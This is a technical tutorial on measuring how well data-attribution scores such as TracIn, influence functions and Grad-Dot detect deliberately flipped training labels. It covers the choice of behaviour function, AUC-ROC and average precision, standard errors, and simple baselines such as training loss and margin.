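The vector p − y acts as the residual. Suppose a network gives an image the probabilities p = (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). If the recorded label is class 1, p − y = (−0.10, 0.07, 0.03) and ‖p − y‖² is 0.016. If the tester flips the label to class 2, p − y becomes (0.90, −0.93, 0.03) and ‖p − y‖² rises to 1.68. Flipping the label multiplies the squared gradient length by 106, even though the image and its features stay the same.

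Now suppose the network keeps training until it learns the wrong label, and its probabilities become (0.03, 0.95, 0.02). With the recorded label still class 2, ‖p − y‖² falls to 0.004. This is below the 0.016 of a clean example at 0.90, so a score from the final model can rank the flipped example lower. TracIn can still catch the error if one of its checkpoints was saved before the network learned the wrong label, because that checkpoint contributes the earlier value of 1.68, which dominates the sum.

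This fits Li, Fan and colleagues' test of ViT-S on CIFAR-10, where TracIn beat final-model self-influence. In the final model, gradient length alone did as well as self-influence, with AUC-ROCs that differed by at most 0.001 across their four CIFAR-10 settings with human labels or 20% uniform flips. Most of the information in self-influence therefore came from gradient length, and TracIn's large gain came from using earlier checkpoints.

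Deeper layers add terms to the gradient, so the tester has to decide which layers to include and how much weight to give each. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on 50,000 ImageNet images with 10% of the labels flipped and ranked the images by normalised self-influence. They then used the attribution scores to learn a weight for each group of parameters, without knowing which labels were flipped. On ViT-B/16, the weights raised TracIn's AUC-ROC from 0.713 to 0.836 and TRAK's from 0.801 to 0.835. On ResNet-18, they raised TracIn's from 0.544 to 0.615 and TRAK's from 0.597 to 0.677. TRAK's lead on ViT-B/16 disappeared with the weights, so much of it may have come from how the two methods treat the layers.

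Dividing by the lengths of both gradients, as cosine similarity does, removes all of this information and gives every example a self-influence of 1.

### Comparing examples within a class

A flipped example harms the model on trusted examples from its true class, but it may appear to help on trusted examples from the class it was wrongly assigned to. Averaging over the whole trusted set can therefore cancel much of the measured harm. Self-influence avoids this problem.

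For the last layer, the gradient dot product between a training example and a trusted example is a label term, (p − y)·(p′ − y′), multiplied by a feature term, f·f′. Take the image from the previous calculation, before the network learned the wrong label, and three trusted examples, one per class. Let the network give each trusted example a probability of 0.90 for its correct class and 0.05 for each of the others. The label terms are:

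| Class of the trusted example | Image with its label flipped to class 2 | Image with its correct label, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1350 | 0.0150 |
| 2 | 0.1395 | −0.0105 |
| 3 | −0.0045 | −0.0045 |

Each column adds up to zero, so if the image's features were equally similar to all three trusted examples, the average would be zero for both labels. The average separates the labels only because images of the same class usually have more similar features. With a feature term of 1 for class 1 and 0.4 for the other two, the averages are −0.027 for the flipped label and 0.003 for the correct one. If class 2 looks much like class 1 and its feature term is 0.9, the flipped label's average shrinks to −0.004. The average is therefore especially likely to miss swaps between similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

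Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, avoid this by averaging separately over the trusted examples of each class and keeping the lowest average. A flipped example should do the most harm to examples of its true class, but that class is unknown, so they take the lowest average across all classes. In the calculation above, the lowest average is −0.135 for the flipped label, whether or not class 2 is similar, and −0.004 or −0.009 for the correct label. This needs the same number of comparisons as an ordinary average.

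Their explanation is that comparing examples from different classes adds little except noise. If the network is equally confident about two correctly labelled examples, the label term is C − 1 times smaller when they belong to different classes than when they share one, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, it is nine times smaller. Its sign also differs, and the sign of the feature term is unpredictable across classes. With two classes, though, the label terms are equal in size. Nguyen and colleagues still found scores close to zero between the two classes of IMDB, a set of film reviews, so the features probably account for the effect there.

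The researchers tested the method with the language models BERT and CodeBERT on three text or code classification datasets and one named-entity dataset, using five random seeds. They trained the models on randomly corrupted labels and checked what share of the top-ranked examples had wrong labels. Class-based scoring found errors more accurately and with less variation than ordinary averaging for the influence function, Grad-Dot and TracIn, but not for cosine similarity. On the named-entity dataset, Grad-Dot improved most for tokens labelled as organisations or miscellaneous names, where the researchers expected errors to be hardest to spot.

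The trusted set can be small. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 clean examples per class and saw no significant change when they tried between 10 and 1,000. However, they took these examples from the dataset they were cleaning, so the model may already have fitted them. Fitting an example shrinks its loss gradient and therefore its contribution to the average, so held-out examples are safer.

### One method, three behaviour functions

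When using a trusted set, the tester also has to choose the behaviour function, which is a model output measured on the trusted examples. The scores should explain changes in this output. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, for 40 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 20% of the labels flipped uniformly. The trusted set contained another 5,000 correctly labelled images, 500 per class. They averaged the results over three training seeds.

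The experiments compared three behaviour functions. The first was the trusted loss, with its sign reversed so that higher values are better. The second was the target logit, the logit of the correct class. The third was the hard margin, the target logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The experiments combined each function with three attribution methods: Grad-Dot on the final model, TracIn with a checkpoint every ten epochs, and LiSSA, an iterative approximation of the influence function. All three methods used only the gradients of the last residual block and the classification layer.

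The table gives average precision, AUC-ROC, and the change in test accuracy (in percentage points) after removing the top 10% of the ranking and retraining from scratch. A random ranking has an average precision of about 0.20, the share of flipped labels.

| Method | Behaviour function | Average precision | AUC-ROC | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | Loss | 0.401 | 0.653 | +0.62 |
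| Grad-Dot | Target logit | 0.345 | 0.598 | −0.45 |
| Grad-Dot | Hard margin | 0.402 | 0.638 | +0.24 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 0.501 | +1.06 |
| TracIn | Target logit | 0.602 | 0.716 | +3.20 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 0.468 | 0.604 | +2.23 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | 0.759 | +1.40 |
| LiSSA | Target logit | 0.421 | 0.642 | +0.11 |
| LiSSA | Hard margin | 0.587 | 0.742 | +2.21 |
| Feature similarity | None | 0.216 | 0.532 | −2.70 |
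| Tangent-kernel similarity | None | 0.197 | 0.475 | −2.01 |
| Random | None | 0.198 | 0.497 | −1.67 |

Replacing the loss with the target logit raised TracIn's average precision from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421. This moved TracIn from last of the three methods to a clear first, ahead of LiSSA, which had been best with the loss. The method that a benchmark ranks first can therefore depend on which of these behaviour functions it uses.

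TracIn did better with the logit at every flip rate from 5% to 40% and in three other image networks. LiSSA had higher average precision with the loss at flip rates of 5% and 10%, and with the hard margin from 20% upwards.

The formula for the last layer suggests why the choice matters. With the loss, the label term contains p′ − y′, which is close to zero for a trusted example that the network classifies confidently and correctly. For the same flipped image as before and a trusted example of its true class, the label term is −0.0135 if the network gives the trusted example the probabilities (0.99, 0.005, 0.005). If the network misclassifies the trusted example with (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), the term is −1.368, about 100 times larger in magnitude. A few difficult trusted examples can therefore dominate a loss-based average. With the target logit, the label term is −0.90 in both cases. This may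 account for TracIn's improvement, but it does not explain why the same change made LiSSA worse, and the experiment does not isolate the cause.

Both similarity scores stayed near chance. They compare a training image with the trusted images but never use the residual, p − y, so they contain no direct information about whether the image's label fits. When Li, Zhao and colleagues added the training image's residual to the feature similarity, average precision rose from 0.218 to 0.337. Adding only the corresponding term for the trusted images raised it to at most 0.224. This supports the point derived above, that much of the evidence of a wrong label is in the training example's own residual.

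The retraining results broadly agree with the detection results. With the target logit, about 3,740 of the 4,500 images in the top 10% of TracIn's ranking had flipped labels, and retraining without those 4,500 images raised accuracy by 3.20 points. With the loss, about 2,420 had flipped labels, and accuracy rose by 1.06 points.

The smaller differences are less reliable. Removing a random 1% of the images (450) lowered accuracy by 2.58 points, while removing a random 10% (4,500) lowered it by only 1.67. Removing fewer random images should not do more damage, so retraining itself probably shifted the results by as much as some of the reported gains.

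### Treating the behaviour function as part of the method

Rankings can differ even when a method approximates its target well. Li, Zhao and colleagues also trained a logistic regression model on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and calculated exactly how one gradient step on each training image changed the model's outputs. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by loss had a τ of 0.747 with the ranking by hard margin and 0.408 with the ranking by target logit. Because the changes were calculated exactly, the disagreement came entirely from the choice of output.

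If one behaviour function always rises when another does, as the log-odds of the correct class does with its probability, both rank training examples in the same order by their exact effects on a single target. The orders can differ once the effects are averaged over a trusted set. Suppose one training example lowers the correct-class probability of a trusted image from 0.99 to 0.98, and another lowers that of a different trusted image from 0.50 to 0.45. The second does about ten times more harm when measured by loss (0.105 against 0.010), but the first does more when measured by log-odds (0.70 against 0.20).

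A label-flipping result therefore measures an attribution method together with its behaviour function. Reporting only that "TracIn scored 0.501" would be misleading if TracIn also scored 0.716 on the same trained models in the same experiment. A useful report lists the targets, behaviour function, layers and averaging method next to each AUC-ROC.

A fair comparison gives each method the same chance to use a suitable behaviour function, even if different methods use different ones. The tester can run every method with the same short list of behaviour functions and publish all the results. To report one number per method, the tester should choose each method's behaviour function on one corrupted dataset and grade the method on another, so that the choice does not depend on the mask used for grading.

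## Measuring how well the scores separate flipped from clean examples

Once every training example has a score, the tester sorts the examples from most to least suspicious and compares the order with the corruption mask. Suppose a tiny dataset has three flipped examples (F) and seven clean ones (C), and a method ranks them like this:

F C F C C F C C C C

Most of the flipped examples rank near the top, but three clean examples rank above the lowest-ranked flipped one. Whether that is a good result depends partly on how many examples someone is willing to check.

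### The ROC curve and its area

To detect flipped examples from a ranking, the tester chooses a cut-off and flags every example above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of flipped examples that the tester flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples that the tester flags. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible cut-off.

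The curve for the ten examples starts at the bottom left corner and follows the ranking from the top down. Each F moves the curve up by 1/3, and each C moves it right by 1/7. The area under the curve consists of seven columns, one per clean example, each 1/7 wide. Their heights are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 17/21, or 0.81.

The height of each column is the share of flipped examples that rank above that clean example. Averaging the heights gives the share of all flipped–clean pairs that are in the right order. There are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs here, and four are in the wrong order, which again gives 17/21. In general, for n_F flipped and n_C clean examples,

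AUC-ROC = (1/(n_F n_C)) Σ Σ s(f, c), over all flipped f and clean c

where s is 1 if f has the higher score, 1/2 if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, who were using ROC curves to compare imaging systems. The average over pairs is also the statistic behind the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. It uses only the order of the scores, so their scale and the shape of their distribution don't matter.

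Nobody has to compare the pairs one by one, which for 5,000 flipped and 45,000 clean examples would mean 225 million comparisons. The tester can number the ranking from the bottom, add up the positions of the flipped examples to get R, and compute

AUC-ROC = (R − n_F(n_F + 1)/2) / (n_F n_C)

In the example, the flipped examples are in positions 10, 8 and 5 from the bottom, so R = 10 + 8 + 5 = 23, and (23 − 6)/21 = 17/21. Tied examples share the average of their positions.

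Ties can lower the AUC-ROC. If a method only marks examples as suspicious or not, all examples with the same mark are tied, and the AUC-ROC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. Flagging the top three of the ten examples gives a TPR of 2/3 and an FPR of 1/7, so the AUC-ROC drops from 0.81 to 0.76 even though the flags come from the same ranking. It is better to compute the AUC-ROC from the original scores when they are available.

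### The inspection curve

Koh and Liang's spam experiment, the TracIn paper and the quanda toolkit all use a different curve, which plots the fraction of flipped examples found against the fraction of the whole ranking inspected. Marketing analysts call this a lift chart, but they rank households and usually plot the number of buyers found rather than the fraction.

The area under the inspection curve is easy to confuse with AUC-ROC, since both are an "area under the curve" and a random ranking scores 0.5 on both. To see how they are related, pick a random example from the whole dataset and ask what share of the flipped examples rank above it. With probability 1 − π the example is clean, and the share is on average the AUC-ROC. With probability π it is flipped, and on average half of the flipped examples rank above it, if it counts as half above itself. The area is therefore

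A = π/2 + (1 − π) · AUC-ROC

*ROC Curve, Lift Chart and Calibration Plot* (Vuk and Curk, 2006) derives the same relation for the lift chart, except that the area is multiplied by the number of positive examples. For the ten examples, the inspection area is 0.15 + 0.7 × 17/21, or about 0.72.

Even a perfect method has to inspect the flipped examples before it has found them all, so its area is 1 − π/2 instead of 1. That is 0.95 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.85 at 30%. Areas from tests with different flip rates are therefore not comparable until the tester converts them:

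AUC-ROC = (A − π/2) / (1 − π)

An area of 0.80 under the inspection curve corresponds to an AUC-ROC of 0.83 at a 10% flip rate but 0.93 at 30%. Bareeva and colleagues, who flipped 30% of the labels, derive quanda's mislabelling score from this area. Anyone comparing this score with a published AUC-ROC should first check whether the software has rescaled it.

Papers often report only one point on the curve. If a method has found a fraction y of the flipped examples after inspecting a fraction x of the ranking, then

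- precision, the share of inspected examples that are flipped, is πy/x
- the false positive rate is (x − πy)/(1 − π)

On CIFAR-10, TracIn placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking, which gives one such point. If the share were exactly 80% and 10% of all labels were flipped, the precision would be 0.40, compared with 0.50 for a perfect ranking, and the false positive rate would be 0.13. The AUC-ROC could still be anything from 0.69 to 0.97, depending on how the flipped examples are ordered within the first 20% and within the rest. The result therefore shows how many wrong labels a reviewer would find by checking the first 20%, but gives little information about the ranking as a whole.

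### What the flip rate does to precision

AUC-ROC doesn't depend directly on the flip rate, so a reviewer can't tell from it how many of the flagged examples will turn out to be mislabeled.

Suppose the clean scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the flipped scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2.33. The difference between a random flipped score and a random clean one then has a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of √2. This difference is positive with probability 0.95, so the AUC-ROC is 0.95 regardless of the flip rate.

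Suppose a reviewer inspects the highest-scoring examples, checking as many as there are flipped labels. In a dataset of 5,000 examples with a 10% flip rate, the reviewer checks 500 and finds about 346 flipped labels, a precision of 0.69. At a 1% flip rate, the reviewer checks 50 and finds about 21, a precision of 0.42. The scores separate the two groups equally well in both cases, but at the lower rate there are 99 clean examples for every flipped one instead of nine, so a larger share of the highest scores belong to clean examples.

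The general formula is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

A cut-off chosen on the flipped-label test can be much less precise on real data. With 10% of labels flipped, the cut-off flags 69% of the flipped examples and 3.4% of the clean ones, a precision of 0.69. If only 1% of the labels in the real dataset are wrong and the score distributions stay the same, precision falls to 0.17. The distributions may also change, because wrong labels can reinforce one another when the flip rate is high.

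### Rankings with the same area

AUC-ROC also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, wherever it is in the ranking. The table shows three rankings of three flipped and seven clean examples, each with four such pairs.

| Ranking | AUC-ROC | Average precision | Precision at 2 | Precision at 3 | Inspected to find all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F F C C C C F C C C | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 7 |
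| F C F C C F C C C C | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 6 |
| C F F C F C C C C C | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 5 |

Precision at k is the share of flipped examples among the top k. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the flipped examples. For the middle ranking, the values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average to 0.72.

The top ranking would suit someone who has time to check only two examples. The bottom one has the lowest average precision, but it lets a reviewer find all the errors after checking the fewest examples. Similarly, Hanley and McNeil point out that two ROC curves can cross and still have the same area under them. Comparing only the areas would then miss a real difference between the methods.

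Average precision is higher for the top ranking because it gives more weight to mistakes near the top. In the middle ranking, swapping either the second and third examples or the fifth and sixth corrects one pair and raises AUC-ROC by 1/21, or about 0.05. The first swap raises average precision by 0.11, but the second raises it by only 0.03.

The difference can be large in real tests. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, Grad-Dot with the target logit had an AUC-ROC of only 0.598, but 99.5% of the examples in the top 1% of its ranking had flipped labels. The best option can also depend on the measure. For LiSSA in the same experiment, the trusted loss had a slightly higher AUC-ROC, but the hard margin had the higher average precision. In the top 5% of the ranking, precision was 0.940 for the hard margin and 0.798 for the loss, so the hard margin is the better choice for someone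 who has time to check only that 5%.

### Which measure to report

Researchers often recommend average precision, or the almost identical area under the precision-recall curve, when one group is much smaller than the other. Bareeva and colleagues give this reason for using it in some of quanda's other tests, where false positives are common. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the general rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They argue that imbalance alone does not make the precision-recall area better for comparing models, and that using this measure can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positive examples are more common.

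Label errors may be concentrated in a few classes. If 20% of the labels are wrong in one class and 1% in another, average precision may rise because a method improves in the first class, even though it still misses the errors in the second. Reporting results for each class separately would reveal this.

Average precision is more suitable when people will check only the top of the ranking, because it gives more weight to mistakes there. AUC-ROC is more suitable for comparing how well methods separate the two groups across several flip rates. Average precision is harder to compare in that case because a random ranking scores about π, which changes with the flip rate.

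Precision at k is the clearest measure when the review budget is known, for example when an expert can review 200 examples. It can reach 1 only if at least k examples are flipped, so a 10% flip rate limits precision in the top 20% to 0.50. Pickler and colleagues set k to the number of wrong labels, partly because they object to comparing detectors at different operating points. At that k, precision equals recall, the share of flipped examples found, because the number of clean examples flagged equals the number of flipped ones missed. Their false negative rate is one minus that value.

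Some methods produce a set of flagged examples instead of a ranking. F1 combines the precision P and recall R of such a set:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P and R are calculated for the flipped examples, so a method that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0. It would score above 0 on the weighted F1 in Goswami and colleagues' benchmark.

F1 is less useful for a ranking, since it depends on the cut-off the tester chooses. In the example ranking F C F C C F C C C C, flagging the first three examples gives a precision and recall of 2/3, and flagging the first six gives a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. F1 is 0.67 in both cases, though the second requires inspecting twice as many examples. Some papers report the best F1 over all cut-offs. Finding that cut-off requires the corruption mask, so the result is better than a user without the mask could expect.

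To compare a ranking with a method that decides for itself how many examples to flag, the tester can flag the same number of examples from the top of the ranking. Pickler and colleagues did this for confident learning, a family of methods that estimate which labels are wrong from a model's predicted probabilities. On the worst human labels of CIFAR-10, one variant of confident learning missed 16.75% of the errors, while a ranking based on predictions averaged over training missed 13.75% with the same number of flags.

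The number of flags can itself be misleading. As Li, Fan and colleagues point out, if a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, the flagged share of the dataset is

ρ · R / P

A method with a precision and recall of 0.5 flags as many examples as there are errors, but half of its flags are wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues compared their own gradient-based detector with confident learning over 11 noisy settings. The mean AUC-ROCs were close, at 0.958 for their detector and 0.969 for confident learning, but the flagged sets differed in size and precision. Their detector flagged on average 74% as many examples as there were errors, with a precision of 0.94. Confident learning flagged 93% as many, with a precision of 0.85, so it was better for estimating how many labels were wrong but flagged more clean examples.

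Most label-flipping tests should report AUC-ROC and average precision, together with the flip rate and the number of flipped examples. Reporting precision at one or two realistic values of *k* takes little extra work. If the top-*k* cut-off falls within a group of tied scores, the tester should use the expected result of choosing among the tied examples at random. If *r* places remain in the top *k* and *a* of the *t* tied examples are flipped, the expected number of flipped examples in those places is *r* · *a*/*t*.

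### When a perfect detector cannot score 1

An AUC-ROC of 1 requires every flipped example to rank above every clean one. Even a good detector may be unable to achieve this if the mask is wrong about some labels.

Many datasets contain errors before anyone flips a label. George and colleagues note that this is true of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, all common choices for this test. Let e be the share of the supposedly clean examples whose labels were already wrong. Imagine a detector that ranks all wrong labels above all correct ones but can't tell a planted error from an original one. When it compares a flipped example with a supposedly clean one, it is right with probability 1 − e. In the remaining cases both labels are wrong, and the flipped example comes first half of the time. The expected AUC-ROC is therefore

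1 − e + e/2 = 1 − e/2

The opposite problem arises when the mask marks labels that are in fact correct. If this is true of a share d of the supposedly flipped examples, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of

1 − (d + e)/2

If the tester draws new labels from all C classes and marks every redrawn label as flipped, d is 1/C, so the ceiling is 0.95 with ten classes and 0.75 with two. In a two-class dataset, flipping a wrong label makes it correct. If a share e of the original labels was wrong, then d equals e, and the ceiling is 1 − e.

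Original errors reduce AUC-ROC slightly but precision much more. Suppose the original error rate is 3.3%, the average that Goswami and colleagues cite for widely used datasets, and the tester flips 10% of the labels in a dataset with many classes. The AUC-ROC ceiling is about 0.98. About 13% of the labels are now wrong, but the mask includes only the 10% that were flipped. If the tester inspects as many examples as were flipped, a perfect error detector would have a precision of about 0.77, because the rest of the inspected examples would be real errors that the mask marks as clean.

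These ceilings apply only to a detector that treats random flips and original mistakes alike. A method that finds the flips but misses the original mistakes, which tend to be on ambiguous images, can score above 1 − e/2 and even reach 1. A method with a higher AUC-ROC may therefore be worse at finding the errors a user cares about.

A manual check of the highest-ranked "clean" examples, like Zhu and Cangelosi's check of MNIST, shows how much this matters. If the tester then corrects the mask, the checked examples should come from the top of every method's ranking. Checking only one method's ranking would remove its apparent false positives and leave those of the other methods. Some cases will remain undecided. George and colleagues find no single definition of "mislabelled" that works when an input could reasonably belong to more than one class.

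### The standard error of one AUC-ROC

With 500 flipped and 4,500 clean examples, AUC-ROC is an average over 2.25 million pairs. If the pairs were independent, an AUC-ROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of only 0.0002. But each flipped example appears in 4,500 pairs, and an unusually low score affects all of them. Hanley and McNeil's formula accounts for this. With A for the AUC-ROC,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_F − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_F n_C)

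Q₁ is the probability that two random flipped examples both rank above one random clean example, and Q₂ is the probability that one random flipped example ranks above two random clean ones. The tester can estimate both from the scores or use Hanley and McNeil's approximations:

Q₁ = A/(2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

For A = 0.9, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The standard error is then about 0.009, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.88 to 0.92.

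Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 500 flipped examples, because they are the smaller group. With 50 flipped and 4,950 clean examples, the standard error rises to 0.029, and adding more clean examples would barely reduce it. With 5,000 flipped and 45,000 clean examples, as in CIFAR-10 at a 10% flip rate, the standard error falls to 0.003.

### Comparing two methods on the same mask

Suppose one method has an AUC-ROC of 0.90 and another 0.92 on the same 500 flipped and 4,500 clean examples. If the two results were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.013, and a gap of 0.02 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. However, both methods scored the same examples, and a flipped label that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. If r is the correlation between the two AUC-ROCs, the variance of their difference is

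SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂

With r = 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.006, and the same gap equals 3.5 standard errors. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), provides a table for estimating r from the correlations between the scores. The table assumes normal distributions, which attribution scores often do not follow.

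DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, avoid this assumption. Their test starts by giving each flipped example the share of clean examples that it outranks. In the ten-example ranking these values are 7/7, 6/7 and 4/7, and their average is the AUC-ROC. Each clean example likewise gets the share of flipped examples that outrank it. The tester computes these values for both methods and takes the difference for each example. If v_F is the variance of the differences among the flipped examples and v_C their variance among the clean ones, the squared standard error of the difference in AUC-ROC is

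v_F/n_F + v_C/n_C

Average precision has no equally simple formula for its sampling error. The tester can instead resample the flipped and clean examples with replacement many times, recompute both methods' average precision on each resample, and look at the spread of the difference.

### Why one trained model is not enough

All of these calculations treat the examples as independent. That is reasonable for scans of different patients, because one patient's scan does not affect another's. In a label-flipping test, however, all the scores come from one model trained on all the examples. A different seed could raise or lower thousands of scores together, and a different mask would also change what the model learns. Resampling the examples with replacement does not capture this variation, because it reuses the scores of a single trained model.

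The standard error from one run therefore reflects only the uncertainty from sampling examples for that particular model, and it can be much too small for a claim about the attribution method in general. For Grad-Dot with the trusted loss, Li, Zhao and colleagues report a spread of ±0.020 across three seeds, while Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.003 for a single run of that size.

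When every run has its own mask and seed, the tester can treat each run as one observation and apply a paired t-test to the differences in AUC-ROC. To be significant at the 5% level, the average difference must be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences with three runs, but only about 0.8 times with nine.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, needs at least six runs to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05. With five, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, even if one method wins every time.

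Li, Fan and colleagues used this test across 22 combinations of dataset, label noise and network, with five training seeds for each. Their detector beat every other score computed from the final model in all 22 combinations, which gives a p-value of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, the smallest the test can produce for 22 pairs. The detector had a mean AUC-ROC of 0.949 and TracIn had 0.935, with a p-value of 0.33 for the difference. Many of the combinations use the same images with different labels, and they use only two networks between them, so the 22 results are not independent. The consistent wins are still informative, but the p-value of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ overstates how certain it is that the detector would also win on a new dataset or network.

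## Baselines the attribution method has to beat

Random order has an expected AUC-ROC of 0.5, and any score that tends to rise when a label is unexpected will beat it. Many such scores do not measure how an example changed the model. Training loss, for example, measures how badly the model fits an example. On the worst human labels of CIFAR-10, TracIn had an AUC-ROC of 0.934 in Li, Fan and colleagues' test, while ranking by loss after two epochs gave 0.980. A tester who compared TracIn only with random order would miss that ranking by loss did better with much less compute.

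### Seven baselines and what they control for

The table lists common baselines, roughly in order of how much compute they need. p is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label, and for every baseline a high score means that the label is suspect.

| Baseline | How to compute it | Extra work | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Shuffle the examples | None | The score contains some information about which labels are wrong |
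| Training loss | −log p in the final model | One pass over the data | The score adds something to how badly the model fits the label |
| Logit margin | Highest logit of any other class, minus the logit of the recorded class | The same pass | The score adds something to how strongly the model favours another class |
| Gradient norm | Length of the example's loss gradient | One gradient per example | The inverse Hessian, or the comparison with other examples, is useful |
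| Nearest-neighbour disagreement | Share of the k most similar training examples that have a different label | A similarity search | The trained model adds something to the similarities in the data |
| Loss or margin averaged over training | Average over epochs or checkpoints | Saving the outputs of each epoch | The advantage doesn't come only from using earlier stages of training |
| Out-of-sample confidence | 1 − p in a model trained without the example | Several training runs | The score finds errors that held-out predictions miss |

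Loss and margin can rank examples differently when there are more than two classes. Suppose a model with eight classes gives the recorded label a probability of 0.30 for each of two images, so both have a loss of 1.20. For the first image, one other class has a probability of 0.65, and the margin is log(0.65/0.30) = 0.77. For the second, each of the other seven classes has a probability of 0.10, and the margin is −1.10. The first image is more suspicious by margin because the model favours a specific alternative. With two classes, the recorded label's probability determines the margin, so the two rankings are identical.

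Gradient norm is a useful control for the influence function, but not for TracIn's self-influence, which is a sum of squared gradient norms. A better control for TracIn is the loss or margin averaged over the checkpoints TracIn uses.

Nearest-neighbour disagreement needs features that place similar examples close together, such as the outputs of a pretrained network. If all the neighbours truly belong to the same class as the example, then with flip rate π and C classes, the expected disagreement is π for a clean label and 1 − π/(C − 1) for a flipped one. With ten classes and a 10% flip rate, the values are 0.10 and 0.99. With two classes and a 40% flip rate, they are 0.40 and 0.60, so this baseline gets much weaker as the neighbours' labels become less reliable.

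To compute out-of-sample confidence, the tester splits the data into K parts and trains K models, each without one of the parts. Each example then gets a prediction from the model that wasn't trained on it. This is close to what self-influence is meant to estimate, except that cross-validation removes many examples at once instead of one.

### Which simple scores are hardest to beat

Pickler and colleagues compared many simple detectors by breaking each one down into three choices:

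- **Gathering:** whether the model that scores an example also trained on it (in-sample) or not (out-of-sample).
- **Disagreement measure:** how to turn the model's output and the recorded label into a number, for example with the loss or the logit margin.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the numbers from different epochs, for example by using only the last one or by averaging.

Ranking by final training loss is thus in-sample, with loss as the measure and no averaging. AUM, another known detector, averages the logit margin over all epochs. Breaking detectors down in this way also reveals combinations that nobody had tried. The one that Pickler and colleagues recommend averages the model's probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin from the averages. If p̄_k is the average probability of class k and y is the recorded class, the score is

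D(z) = max log p̄_k − log p̄_y, over all classes k other than y

Averaging the recorded label's probability across epochs helps because a network usually learns wrong labels later than correct ones. Suppose this probability at four epochs is 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.97 for a flipped image, and 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 for a difficult clean one. At the last epoch, the flipped image has the lower loss, so it looks less suspicious. But its average probability is 0.43, compared with 0.74 for the clean image.

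The next table shows the percentage of wrong labels that five of the scores missed when as many examples were inspected as there were wrong labels. Clothing1M and Food-101N contain real labelling errors, and the dataset in the last row records human movements.

| Dataset and wrong labels | Final loss | Final margin | Final margin, out-of-sample | Average loss | Margin of average probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
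| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 9.0 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pairflip | 13.3 | 11.7 | 29.1 | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pairflip | 49.3 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 17.2 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M, 38.3% real | 32.3 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 32.1 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N, 18.5% real | 43.8 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 36.2 | 35.1 |
| Human movements, 20% uniform | 33.9 | 31.8 | 25.7 | 5.5 | 8.3 |

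The recommended score missed fewer errors than the final loss in 16 of the benchmark's 17 settings. It had the lowest miss rate, alone or tied, in only five of the 17, although according to the paper's abstract it is the best in most scenarios. Its main strength is that it was usually close to the best. Its largest gain over the final loss was on the CIFAR-100 pairflips, where the margin can detect confusion between two particular classes.

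Out-of-sample prediction was not worth the extra computation. It helped the final margin in only four of the 17 settings, including the human-movement data, where the network had learned many of the wrong labels. Pickler and colleagues suggest that it did poorly elsewhere because each model trains on less data, and because models trained on different parts of the data may differ in overall confidence, which makes their scores hard to compare.

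The benchmark didn't include any influence methods. It therefore shows how strong the simple competition is, but not whether attribution scores can beat it.

### Influence against loss on tabular data

Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) made that comparison directly in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*. Gradient-boosted trees, which are widely used for tabular data, add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the previous ones. The study covered 22 tabular datasets and four implementations.

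The two methods that matter most here are BoostIn, which adapts TracIn by summing over trees instead of checkpoints, and LeafInfSP, a fast approximation of the influence function. The researchers changed 40% of the training labels and added up each training example's influence on a set of validation examples. They then inspected between 5% and 30% of the training data, starting with the most harmful examples, and counted how many changed labels each method found.

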